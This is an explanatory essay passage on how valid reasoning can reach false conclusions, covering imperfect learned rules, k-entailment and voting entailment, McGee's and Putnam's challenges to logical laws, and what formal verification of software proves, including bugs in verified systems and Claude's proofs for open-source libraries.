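The rule holds for all but 2 of every million pairs. From the single true fact that c₁ is rare, the reasoner validly infers that c₂ is rare, then c₃, and so on, until it has drawn 999,999 false conclusions, one for every object other than c₁.

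The score is high because the rule's condition is rarely met. Every pair without c₁ makes the condition false and so counts as a success, even though the rule predicts nothing about that pair. The rule fails for every pair that meets the condition. A reasoner uses a rule only when it believes the condition is met, so it uses this one in the cases where the rule fails, and the error rate for randomly chosen pairs is irrelevant to the reasoner.

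Schiaparelli's software had a rule of this kind: "If the saturation flag is set, the module is turning steadily at the limiting rate." The rule was true whenever the flag was not set, which was almost the whole descent. But the software relied on the rule only while the flag was set, when it was false.

This does not contradict Adams's bound. As a single premise about this world, "for any X and Y, if X is rare then Y is rare" is false, so its uncertainty is 1. The figure of 0.000002 is the uncertainty of the rule for a randomly chosen pair, and a reasoner that starts from c₁ has not chosen its pairs at random. Adams and Levine leave conditionals out of their analysis because the probability of "if P then Q" is plausibly the probability of Q given P, which is zero for the rule about rare objects.

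Scoring each rule only on cases that meet its condition would catch the rule about rare objects. But such cases may be few, which would make the score unreliable. Even a high score covers only cases in which the condition was met, and a reasoner in the middle of a chain may wrongly believe it is met because of an earlier mistake.

Valiant uses a different safeguard. In his system, a learned rule is an approximate equivalence, which has to get both the positive and the negative examples right. Written as an equivalence, the rule would be "Y is rare if and only if something is rare", which is wrong about 999,999 of the million objects, so a learner would reject it. But an equivalence can still be right about most cases just because both sides are usually false. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain genetic marker and one in 1,000 has a certain disease, but nobody has both. "A person has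 the disease if and only if they have the marker" is then true of 99.8 percent of people, but wrong about everyone with the marker.

### One failure and a long chain

In the rare-object example, each false conclusion is one step from the starting fact. Kuželka and colleagues change the example to show the effect of a long chain. Each object is now linked to the next, c₁ to c₂, c₂ to c₃ and so on, and the rule is "if X is rare and X is linked to Y, then Y is rare". As before, only c₁ is rare.

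This rule fails for a single pair, c₁ and c₂, out of about 500 billion. If the reasoner knows all the links and knows that c₁ is rare, it proceeds as follows:

1. c₁ is rare and linked to c₂, so c₂ is rare. This is false, because the rule fails here.
2. c₂ is rare and linked to c₃, so c₃ is rare. This is also false, but the rule does not fail here. It is true of c₂ and c₃, because c₂ is not in fact rare.
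3. The same step repeats up to c₁₀₀₀₀₀₀.

The reasoner again reaches 999,999 false conclusions, and this time all of them come from one failure. From line 2 onwards, the reasoner applies a true instance of the rule to a false input from an earlier step. Someone who checked the rule against the world at any point after the first link would find it true.

### k-entailment

Kuželka and colleagues respond by limiting which conclusions a reasoner may draw. Their first method, k-entailment, allows a conclusion only if the reasoner can prove it from the rules and the given facts about some group of at most k objects. The group must include every object in the conclusion, and the facts about the group must not contradict the rules. A proof may start only from given facts, so the reasoner cannot rebuild a long chain by using one conclusion as a premise for the next.

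The ban on contradictions limits their effects. Suppose the reasoner knows that c₁ is rare and that c₂ is not. In classical logic this contradicts the rule about rare objects, so every sentence follows. Under k-entailment with k = 2, the reasoner concludes nothing from the pair c₁ and c₂, and the contradiction affects only groups that contain both objects.

In the linked example, 2-entailment allows only one false conclusion, that c₂ is rare, because concluding that c₃ is rare would require facts about three objects. In general, k-entailment allows at most k − 1 false conclusions in this example. But it does not help with the original rule about rare objects, because each false conclusion in that example needs only two objects, c₁ and the one the conclusion is about.

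The method comes with a bound. Let n be the number of objects and Q the share of k-object groups in which all the rules hold. Let a be the number of places in the property or relation that the conclusions are about, so a is 1 for "Y is rare" and 2 for "X likes Y". Then

number of false conclusions ≤ (1 − Q) · nᵏ · kᵃ

If the rules hold in a group and the given facts are true, valid inference within that group yields only true conclusions. So every false conclusion must come from a group in which some rule fails. There are at most (1 − Q) · nᵏ such groups, and each can support at most kᵃ conclusions about that property or relation.

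In the linked example, 1 − Q is about 2 in a trillion, and the bound is 4. For the original rule, 1 − Q is 2 in a million, and the bound is 4,000,000. The reasoner can be wrong about at most a million objects, so the second bound guarantees nothing. If k is greater than a, the bound becomes useless in a large enough domain, because with k and Q fixed it grows as nᵏ while the number of possible conclusions grows only as nᵃ.

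If k equals a, the guaranteed limit on the share of errors does not get worse as the domain grows. Kuželka and colleagues give the example of a rule predicting that fans of the Coen brothers like the Coen brothers' films. The conclusion "X likes Y" mentions two objects, and the rule needs facts about only those two.

### Voting entailment

Voting entailment also requires enough different groups to support the conclusion. For a chosen fraction γ, at least γ · nᵏ⁻ᵃ groups of k objects, and always at least one, must each k-entail it. With a million objects (n = 1,000,000), k = 2, a = 1 and γ = 0.001, a conclusion needs 1,000 such groups.

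In the rare-object example, only one pair supports each false conclusion. For instance, only the pair of c₁ and c₂ supports "c₂ is rare". The reasoner draws none of these conclusions because none gets more than one vote. It keeps the true statement that c₁ is rare, because this is a given fact and every pair containing c₁ supports it.

As long as γ · nᵏ⁻ᵃ is at least 1, the bound becomes

number of false conclusions ≤ (1 − Q) · nᵃ · kᵃ / γ

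The table compares the methods on both examples, with k = 2 and γ = 0.001.

| | Rule about rare objects | Linked version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the rule fails | 999,999 | 1 |
| False conclusions, classical inference | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| False conclusions, 2-entailment | 999,999 | 1 |
| Bound for 2-entailment | 4,000,000 | 4 |
| False conclusions, voting | 0 | 0 |
| Bound for voting | 4,000 | 0.004 |

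Dividing the voting bound by nᵃ shows that the share of false conclusions is at most (1 − Q) · kᵃ / γ for a domain of any size. The bounds hold even if an adversary chooses which facts the reasoner receives, provided that those facts are true and that Q is the rules' actual score in the domain where the reasoner uses them.

A reasoner usually has to estimate Q from other objects, which weakens the guarantee considerably. Kuželka and colleagues assume that the training and test objects are both uniform random samples from one larger world, though they acknowledge that uniform sampling is not always possible or desirable. They add an allowance for chance to 1 − Q. For one fixed rule, k = 2, 10,000 objects in each sample and 95 percent confidence, the allowance is 0.027. If the learner picked the rule from 1,000 candidates, it rises to 0.046. Even when the fixed rule never fails in training,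 the bound on the share of false conclusions about a one-place property is 0.054/γ, which is less than 1 only if a conclusion needs votes from more than 540 pairs.

Giving rules numerical weights does not automatically avoid the problem. Markov logic networks, a well-known method that does this, are commonly used to find the single most probable state of the world. Kuželka and colleagues point out that this can produce as many errors as classical inference in both examples, because in the most probable state the rules hold everywhere, so every object is rare. With a rule that friends of smokers smoke and only a little evidence, the method tends to predict that everybody smokes or that nobody does.

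### True conclusions lost

Both restrictions reject conclusions that follow validly from the rules, some of which are true. Suppose a river runs through ten lakes, and whenever one lake is polluted, so is the next one downstream, without exception. If lake 1 is polluted, a reasoner using classical inference correctly concludes that the other nine are too. With k = 3, the reasoner may conclude only that lakes 2 and 3 are polluted. If a water sample showed that lake 3 was polluted, the reasoner could go on to lakes 4 and 5, because the pollution in lake 3 would then be a given fact and not a conclusion.

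A larger k would recover the missing lakes but weaken the bound. The choice of k depends on how much the reasoner trusts the rule. If the rule has no exceptions, the restriction only blocks true conclusions. Kuželka and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, classical inference worked well when the evidence concerned few objects, but less well than other methods when it concerned many. Their analysis explains this, because an imperfect rule has fewer chances to fail in a small domain.

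Voting loses conclusions that have few independent sources of support. Suppose Bob has two friends, Alice and Eve, and the rule is that friends of smokers smoke. If a conclusion needs two votes, the reasoner infers that Bob smokes only when it knows that both friends do. That threshold is sensible for smoking, because one friend's habit is weak evidence, but much less so for a rule such as "if X is Y's mother and X carries a certain variant in her mitochondrial DNA, then Y carries it too". This rule is very reliable, since people normally inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. But each person has one biological mother, so with k = 2 every new conclusion gets a single vote, and any threshold above one rejects them all. Lowering the threshold to one vote would restore them, but voting entailment would then be no stricter than k-entailment.

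## Whether the fault always lies in a premise

Voting and k-entailment keep an imperfect rule but restrict its use. A critic could object that this is needlessly complicated, because an imperfect rule is just a false premise, which the reasoner should correct or drop. On this view, whenever careful reasoning reaches a false conclusion, the argument was unsound, and the only thing left to explain is how the reasoner came to hold a false premise.

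A short proof supports the view that the fault always lies in a premise. Suppose a reasoner infers Q from P, where P is true and Q is false. Adding the premise "if P then Q" makes the argument valid by modus ponens, but that premise is false because P is true and Q is not. So one can write down a false premise to blame for any step from truth to falsehood.

This works for every kind of reasoner. Schiaparelli's software relied on "if the flag is set, the module is turning steadily at the limiting rate". A driver who expects the car to start relies on "nothing will prevent it". The qualification problem then becomes the difficulty of knowing whether that premise is true. A program trained on examples to forecast rain when air pressure falls relies on "falling pressure brings rain".

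### Rules that are not premises

Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows that a reasoner can't hold all its rules as premises. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** So the two sides are equal to each other.

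The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, because it has not yet accepted C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". It grants C when Achilles asks, but then it wants D, "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true", and after D it wants E. Months later Achilles is still writing down new premises, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

The Tortoise accepts every premise it is offered but never gets to Z, because it lacks the practice of drawing conclusions from premises. The philosopher Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, describes a rule of inference as a pattern of transitions between beliefs, not as a further belief or even an infinite family of them. Such a rule can be built into the way a computer goes from one state to the next.

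A built-in rule need not be a rule of logic. In Williamson's example, a person's simple grasp of physics leads them from "this is a rock" to "this will not float in water". If the rock is pumice, which holds enough air to float, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The person may never have considered the statement "no rocks float", so a list of everything they believed beforehand could contain no falsehood.

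The rule that rocks sink was never logically valid, since some rocks, such as pumice, float. Nor is the inference from "it rained last night" to "the streets are wet", which Boghossian (2018) discusses. Such a rule may work in a wide range of cases without guaranteeing its conclusion. The pumice example therefore fits the principle that a valid argument with a false conclusion has a false premise. It shows that someone can follow all their own rules correctly without reasoning validly.

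A defender of the deflationary view could propose rewriting the reasoner so that "no rocks float" is a stored premise and only rules of logic are built in. This is compatible with Carroll's regress, which shows only that some rule must be built in. The rewritten reasoner would reach the same conclusions about the same rocks, but it would be easier to correct, because deleting that premise would stop it from concluding that pumice sinks. If the rule about rocks is built in instead, adding the true sentence "pumice floats" may not prevent that conclusion, because the rule still applies to every rock.

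Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty for rules of logic. As Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) reconstruct it, nobody can adopt a new logical rule unless they can already infer with it, in which case they don't need to adopt it. For example, if someone never applies general statements to particular cases, telling them "every general statement applies to each of its cases" won't help, because that is another general statement. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the difficulty does not affect every rule. Williamson thinks that people's habits of inference do change in response to evidence, though not simply at will.

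### A symbol that changes what it stands for

An argument can also go wrong when each premise was true at the time the reasoner stored it. Suppose a hospital computer uses the symbol B4 for the patient in bed 4. At nine o'clock a nurse records that B4 is allergic to penicillin, which is true of Alice. At ten Alice moves to another ward and Bob takes the bed. At eleven a doctor records that B4 has pneumonia, which is true of Bob. The computer then reasons:

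1. B4 is allergic to penicillin.
2. B4 has pneumonia.
3. So some patient has pneumonia and is allergic to penicillin.

The argument has a valid form but equivocates on B4. Its conclusion is false if Alice and Bob are the only patients. If B4 means Alice throughout, line 2 is false, and if it means Bob, line 1 is false.

Philosophers have debated a human version. Externalism about thought is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. In 1992 Boghossian imagined a man, Peter, who remembers that Pavarotti once swam in a certain lake. Someone then moves Peter, without his noticing, to Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth with its own Pavarotti. In time, his new thoughts about "Pavarotti" are about the twin. After hearing the twin sing, Peter concludes that the singer he heard once swam in that lake.

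Boghossian argued that if externalism is right, Peter's two uses of the name pick out different men, and Peter can't discover this by introspection. Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* describes such a thinker as "disposed to perform logically invalid inferences, thinking that they are perfectly valid". Faria (2015) stresses that Boghossian meant this as an objection to externalism, because he found the consequence absurd. Others accept the consequence. De Sá Pereira holds that a reasoner is blind to the reasoning they are performing, and that only logical and formal abilities are in the head.

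The consequence is not absurd for the hospital computer. It has two identical tokens of B4, and unless someone designed it to record who was in the bed and when, nothing in its memory could reveal the change.

Defenders of the deflationary view can answer this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* reports that some externalists take "Pavarotti" to mean the twin in both of Peter's premises, which makes his argument valid but his memory of the lake false. Likewise, one could read B4 at eleven o'clock as meaning Bob everywhere, so that the nurse's entry has become false. This reading is reasonable, since the computer treats both entries as current. But it explains the error less convincingly, because the nurse recorded a fact about Alice and that fact has not changed.

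### McGee's election

Neither the rock nor the hospital bed casts doubt on logic itself. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argues that even this central rule sometimes leads from premises we rightly believe to a conclusion we should not believe. Shortly before the US presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind in third place. Someone who had read the polls could reason:

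1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Line 1 is certain because only two Republicans were in the race, and the polls support line 2. Yet line 3 seems wrong, because if Reagan doesn't win, the winner will almost certainly be Carter. Zucchi observes in *Language and logic* that even now that we know the result, both premises seem true and the conclusion seems false. We often give up a premise when the conclusion is unbelievable, but here, as McGee points out, we go on believing both premises.

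Whether the fault lies in a premise depends largely on what "if" means. Textbook logic uses the *material conditional*, on which "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". An alternative is to judge a conditional by the probability of Q given P. Suppose the polls justify giving Reagan a 0.70 probability of winning, Carter 0.29 and Anderson 0.01.

| Line | Probability with the material conditional | Probability of the last part given the "if" parts |
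|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (no "if") | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

By Adams's bound, any conclusion that follows validly from these premises has a probability of at least 0.71. With the material conditional, line 3 means "Reagan or Anderson will win" and has a probability of exactly 0.71. On the other reading, its probability is 0.01/0.30, or about 0.03, far below the bound.

*From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* reports that people who have studied the example seem to agree that the puzzle disappears if its conditionals are read as material conditionals, though they still dispute whether the example is a counterexample to modus ponens. McGee does not object to using the material conditional in science, but he calls it "surely wrong" as an account of ordinary English. Nobody who had seen the polls would say that if Reagan lost, Anderson would win.

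McGee also proves that it is hard to keep modus ponens and give "if" a more natural meaning. English seems to obey a law called exportation, by which "if P and Q, then R" implies "if P, then if Q then R". The core of the proof is this:

1. Q follows logically from "not P, or Q" together with P.
2. So "if (not P, or Q) and P, then Q" is true, since the last part follows logically from the rest.
3. By exportation, "if (not P, or Q), then if P then Q" is also true.
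4. By modus ponens, anyone who accepts "not P, or Q" must accept "if P then Q".

Anyone who accepts exportation, modus ponens and the claim that Reagan or Anderson will win must also accept that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Readers of the 1980 election polls accepted that Reagan or Anderson would win but rejected the conditional. To do so consistently, they had to give up exportation or modus ponens, at least for some conditionals.

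Another reply is that the fault lies in how we interpret the English sentences. In *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024) argue that "a Republican" is ambiguous and that this affects our intuitions about the argument but not its validity. For example, a person may accept line 2 with Reagan in mind, although line 1 is about whichever Republican wins.

McGee himself describes a way to save modus ponens by changing the translation into symbols. If line 1 is translated as "if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will", the argument no longer has the form of modus ponens, and its conclusion doesn't follow. McGee remarks that the choice between changing the logic and changing the translation is sometimes a bit arbitrary.

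Even if McGee is right, his objection doesn't apply to simple conditionals, those with no further "if" inside them. He sees every reason to trust modus ponens for these, and thinks people generalised from them too quickly. A computer can safely use the material conditional as long as its users read its results in the same sense. A program that reaches line 3 has correctly derived "Reagan or Anderson will win". But a user who reads line 3 as advice to bet on Anderson, with the bet cancelled if Reagan wins, has a 3 percent chance of winning if Reagan loses.

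### Putnam's quantum logic

Hilary Putnam challenged a different law, and on physical grounds. The distributive law states that

p and (q or r) is equivalent to (p and q) or (p and r).

According to the distributive law of logic, "it is raining, and it is Monday or Tuesday" is true exactly when "it is raining and it is Monday, or it is raining and it is Tuesday" is true. In *How to Think Quantum-Logically*, Putnam (1974) compares laws of logic like this one with Euclid's geometry, which people regarded as necessary for thousands of years until general relativity gave them reason to abandon it. He argues that quantum mechanics gives us a similar reason to abandon the distributive law.

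Polarised light provides a simple case. A photon polarised at 45 degrees always passes a filter set at 45 degrees, but it has only an even chance of passing a horizontal filter, and the same chance of passing a vertical one. Draw each direction of polarisation as a line through the centre of a sheet of paper. Let p, q and r mean that the photon is polarised at 45 degrees, horizontally and vertically, so that each is true if the photon's state lies on the corresponding line. In quantum logic, "and" gives the points that two regions share, while "or" gives every point one can reach by adding an arrow in one region to an arrow in the other. For a photon polarised at 45 degrees:

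1. Horizontal and vertical arrows add up to any arrow on the sheet, so "q or r" is true.
2. Therefore "p and (q or r)" is true.
3. The diagonal and horizontal lines share only the centre point, which represents no photon, so "p and q" is false. So is "p and r", for the same reason.
4. Therefore "(p and q) or (p and r)" is false, and the distributive law fails.

Putnam applied this to a particle he called Oscar. Oscar has a position and a momentum, but no statement that gives it both a particular position and a particular momentum is ever true. Putnam hoped this would let him treat measurement as finding out what was already the case. He granted that physicists could keep classical logic, but thought they would then have to accept mysterious forces or an unexplained division between observer and system.

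An obvious objection is that "or" has changed its meaning. Maudlin (2018) explains in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory* that an ordinary "q or r" is true only if at least one of q and r is true. For the photon at 45 degrees neither is true, so with the ordinary "or" both sides of the law are false and the law still holds. A physicist could use both kinds of "or" without giving up any classical inference. In *Is logic empirical?*, Bacciagaluppi (2013) accepts quantum logic as a special logic for statements about quantum tests, but notes that Putnam needed it to replace classical logic everywhere.

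The change of meaning also defeats Putnam's purpose. Bacciagaluppi points out that in quantum logic "q or r" can be true when neither q nor r is. So "Oscar has a position" can be true even though Oscar has no particular position for a measurement to reveal.

Putnam had also argued from an experiment in which electrons pass through a barrier with two slits, A and B. With both slits open, they form bright and dark bands on a screen, even when they arrive one at a time. According to Putnam, classical logic predicts a different result, because each electron goes through A or B, and so its chance of landing in a given region should be the average of the chances measured with only A open and with only B open. Maudlin replies that no logic could yield this prediction, because measurements with one slit closed do not establish what happens when both are open. The prediction also requires the premise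 that opening one slit makes no difference to electrons going through the other. The bands are a good reason to reject that premise, so they do not require us to give up the distributive law.

By 1994, Putnam himself had found his proposal unworkable, as he recalls in *A Philosopher Looks at Quantum Mechanics (Again)* (2005). He also withdraws his earlier reasons for rejecting David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions and momenta and which needs no new logic. Bacciagaluppi still allows that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, one can argue that classical "and", "or" and "not" emerge from the quantum ones.

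### Where to look for the fault

These disputes matter in practice when a system detects that one of its conclusions is false and has to decide what to change. If it searches only its stored statements, it will not find the rule about rocks. It does better to check the derivation for a step with true inputs and a false output. If there is no such step, at least one starting premise was false. If there is one, the system should examine the rule it applied there and what each symbol stood for when each input was recorded.

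If the statements came from ordinary language, their translation into logic also needs checking, particularly where one "if" sits inside another. The laws of logic should be the last thing to question. McGee's most promising case against them involves nested conditionals and Putnam's involves quantum physics, but for each case someone has proposed a fix that keeps the laws unchanged.

If the hospital computer assumes that one of its two entries must be false, it may check Bob, find that he has no allergy and delete the nurse's entry. That removes the false conclusion, but also the record of Alice's allergy. The computer should instead keep the entry and attach it to Alice.

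## What a proof about a program or device establishes

The hospital computer could check for a bad step only after it had reached a false conclusion. Engineers can check a program before it runs by proving that it will always behave in a stated way, which is called formal verification. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to proofs that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each wrote in the 1940s about small programs.

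### Specification, model and proof

Formal verification takes three steps:

1. Someone writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program or device must do.
2. Someone describes the program or device as a mathematical object, the *model*. This includes rules for what each instruction does and assumptions about whatever the program relies on, such as memory or a network.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof that everything the model can do meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a small program that accepts only the steps its rules of logic allow, goes through the proof line by line.

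The checker rejects invalid proofs, so it does not matter who wrote a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a model whose proof is rejected has to try again.

```
intention - - - specification ======= model - - - device and surroundings
                               proof
```

The proof covers only the double line. The dashed links, from intention to specification and from model to physical device, are outside it.

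Smith uses a program that factors numbers to show how a specification can fail to capture what the programmer intended. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. If the specification excludes 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1 prevents this, but then no program can meet the specification for 13, which is prime.

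### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Smith's main argument in 1985 was that a proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification, not that either fits the world, because programmers write both in terms of the same model of the problem. He wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". A proof about the Thule warning system would probably not have revealed the problem with the moon, because designers who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too.

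Smith also gives more ordinary examples. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal and so miss bicycles. He once saw cross-traffic get a green light when a tractor was only halfway across a junction, because the system was timed for faster vehicles. Simulations that use the same model as the system do not reveal such mistakes. Smith thinks only experience in the real setting can reveal them.

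Writing a better specification is hard because so many conditions seem too obvious to state. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators under a contract that sets the internal temperature, power consumption, price and volume. The contract does not forbid a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would also count as defective if the customer put a running toaster inside. This is the qualification problem again, applied to a contract instead of a rule about starting a car.

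The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that the idea of verifying programs rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. Deduction can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but it cannot guarantee the physical events that a program causes when it runs on a machine. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

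He was arguing against the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's view that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. When Barwise quoted Hoare in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he left out the words "in any given environment", and a reader objected. Barwise answered that the missing words do not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

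Fetzer's article drew angry replies. One letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that anyone in the field was trying to provide an absolute guarantee. Barwise, a logician, was more sympathetic. He thought both sides were at risk of treating a mathematical model as the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. He agreed that theorems about programs are theorems about models, but said the same is true of theorems about bridges and planets, which engineers use every day. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed computers and know how they work. Models of a computer's users and surroundings are much worse, and Barwise expected the serious failures to come from there.

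Smith had written that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. In *Limiting Program Verification*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) replied that "my jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker also mentions the buttons. If a program only has to do pure mathematics, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, people can check that the specification is what they want, and a proof then covers everything except the hardware.

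Ladkin suggests including the possibility of faulty hardware in the statement to be proved. Engineers can rarely prove that a physical machine will do P, the behaviour its owner wants, but they may be able to prove "either P, or the hardware is faulty". If P then fails, the owner needs a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. By Adams's bound, if the statement is certain and the hardware is faulty in one run out of 10,000, P fails in at most one run out of 10,000. The rate of hardware faults has to be measured, because no proof about the program can supply it.

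Ladkin returned to Fetzer in a 2019 message, *Fetzer*, pointing out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a proof with a single inference shows that any program meets it. So verification is possible, contrary to Fetzer's claim, but the example also shows that a flawless proof can be worthless.

Fetzer was right that a theorem can't guarantee what a machine will do, but it can still be useful. Barwise cites a more modest description by John Dobson and Brian Randell, who say a proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible. Its value then depends on how much harm those errors cause. Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The Schiaparelli lander fits her description, since its software did what its designers had specified. But harm also comes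 from attackers, who often break into computers by exploiting plain coding errors that proofs can exclude.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation, writing test cases, and running the systems while deliberately duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes and returning spurious errors.

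| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make a tool pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A check could never fail |
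| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the programs' surroundings. The reasoning about Chapar's servers, for instance, was valid, but their algorithm assumes a reliable network, and they exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. If the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer one. A user could then see a reply without the request it answered.

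Verdi had a different kind of bug, in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that the computer ran out of the memory reserved for such calls. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

The check that could never fail was in a sample photo-sharing program. One user uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". If a second user sees the message, the photo should be there too. The check was supposed to report an error if the photo was missing. Instead it tested whether the message was empty, immediately after the program had confirmed that the message was "Uploaded".

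Whether IronFleet's specification had a bug is debatable. Its server carried out repeated requests only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never understood the specification to cover repeated requests, and added a comment to the code to make this clear.

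The zero in the table is the best evidence for verification. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to program correctly. They found many such mistakes among the known bugs in comparable unverified systems, even mature ones. However, three systems are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some bugs. They also concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in the underlying compilers, operating systems and hardware.

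The proofs also made the remaining bugs easier to look for. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. The researchers built tests aimed mainly at these parts, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Faults still turn up in the same places. In late 2025 Cryspen, which maintains the verified cryptographic library libcrux, fixed a bug that produced wrong results on some ARM processors. The bug was in unverified code that stood in for an instruction those processors lack. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Raft's core design has a formal specification, but the programmers had to turn it into working code and add features the specification leaves out. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion,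 but Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar one.

### When the machine calculates differently

A model can also be wrong about arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, whole numbers are exact only up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. If a program adds 1 to this number, the result rounds back to 2⁵³. So the computer calculates

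(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

although the true answer is 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) = 1. Suppose a program opens a valve when this result is above 0.5. A proof that uses exact arithmetic establishes that the valve opens, and on the real machine it may stay shut, depending on the order in which the processor adds the numbers.

Rounding error has affected proofs about neural networks, which add up many rounded numbers. A verifier for an image-labeling network tries to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size will change the label. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier only just certified them. For some of these images, they found changes within the certified limit that altered the label when the network ran.

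The researchers had searched for these borderline images, so the study does not show that certified networks often fail, but an attacker would search for them too. The remedy is to account for rounding in the proof. If engineers can show that rounding never changes any label's score by more than e, they need only prove with exact arithmetic that the right label's score always exceeds every other score by more than 2e, since rounding could lower the right label's score by e and raise another label's by e.

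Some processors don't even round correctly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing after a program decompressed them. Engineers traced the loss to one core, or processing unit, of one processor. The core gave 0 instead of 156 for the integer part of 1.1⁵³ and reported no error, although it correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The program used such calculations to work out file sizes and did not write files whose size came out as 0.

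Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, estimate that a few cores in every several thousand of Google's machines are faulty in this way. One such core made a mistake when encrypting that it exactly reversed when decrypting. A message encrypted and decrypted on that core therefore came back intact, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish.

These failures differ from those of Schiaparelli or Chapar. The Facebook program had true inputs and a correct rule but still reached a false result, because the core physically carried out a different step from the one in the program. A proof about the program remains true, but it describes a calculation that did not happen. A computer running a proof checker could fail in the same way, though repeating the check on a different machine makes an undetected error very unlikely.

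### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that verification was limited to small programs or a few very important ones. In 1985 Smith put the limit at several hundred lines. Experts later spent years verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, which is about 8,700 lines long. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

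The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a specification that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. Testing could not cover every input under 64 megabytes, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of them.

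The work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory. In some cases Claude had to repair a library before proving anything about it, and the theorem then covers only the repaired version.

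The guarantee depends on a model of a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory, with the program running as a single thread. It covers 239 specified entry points into the libraries. It does not apply when the same library runs on another kind of processor or with several threads, or when a user calls a function that the 239 test programs never use.

The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions that the processor receives, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to verify compiled programs, and describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a much more common type of processor. The remaining assumptions are about the processor and operating system.

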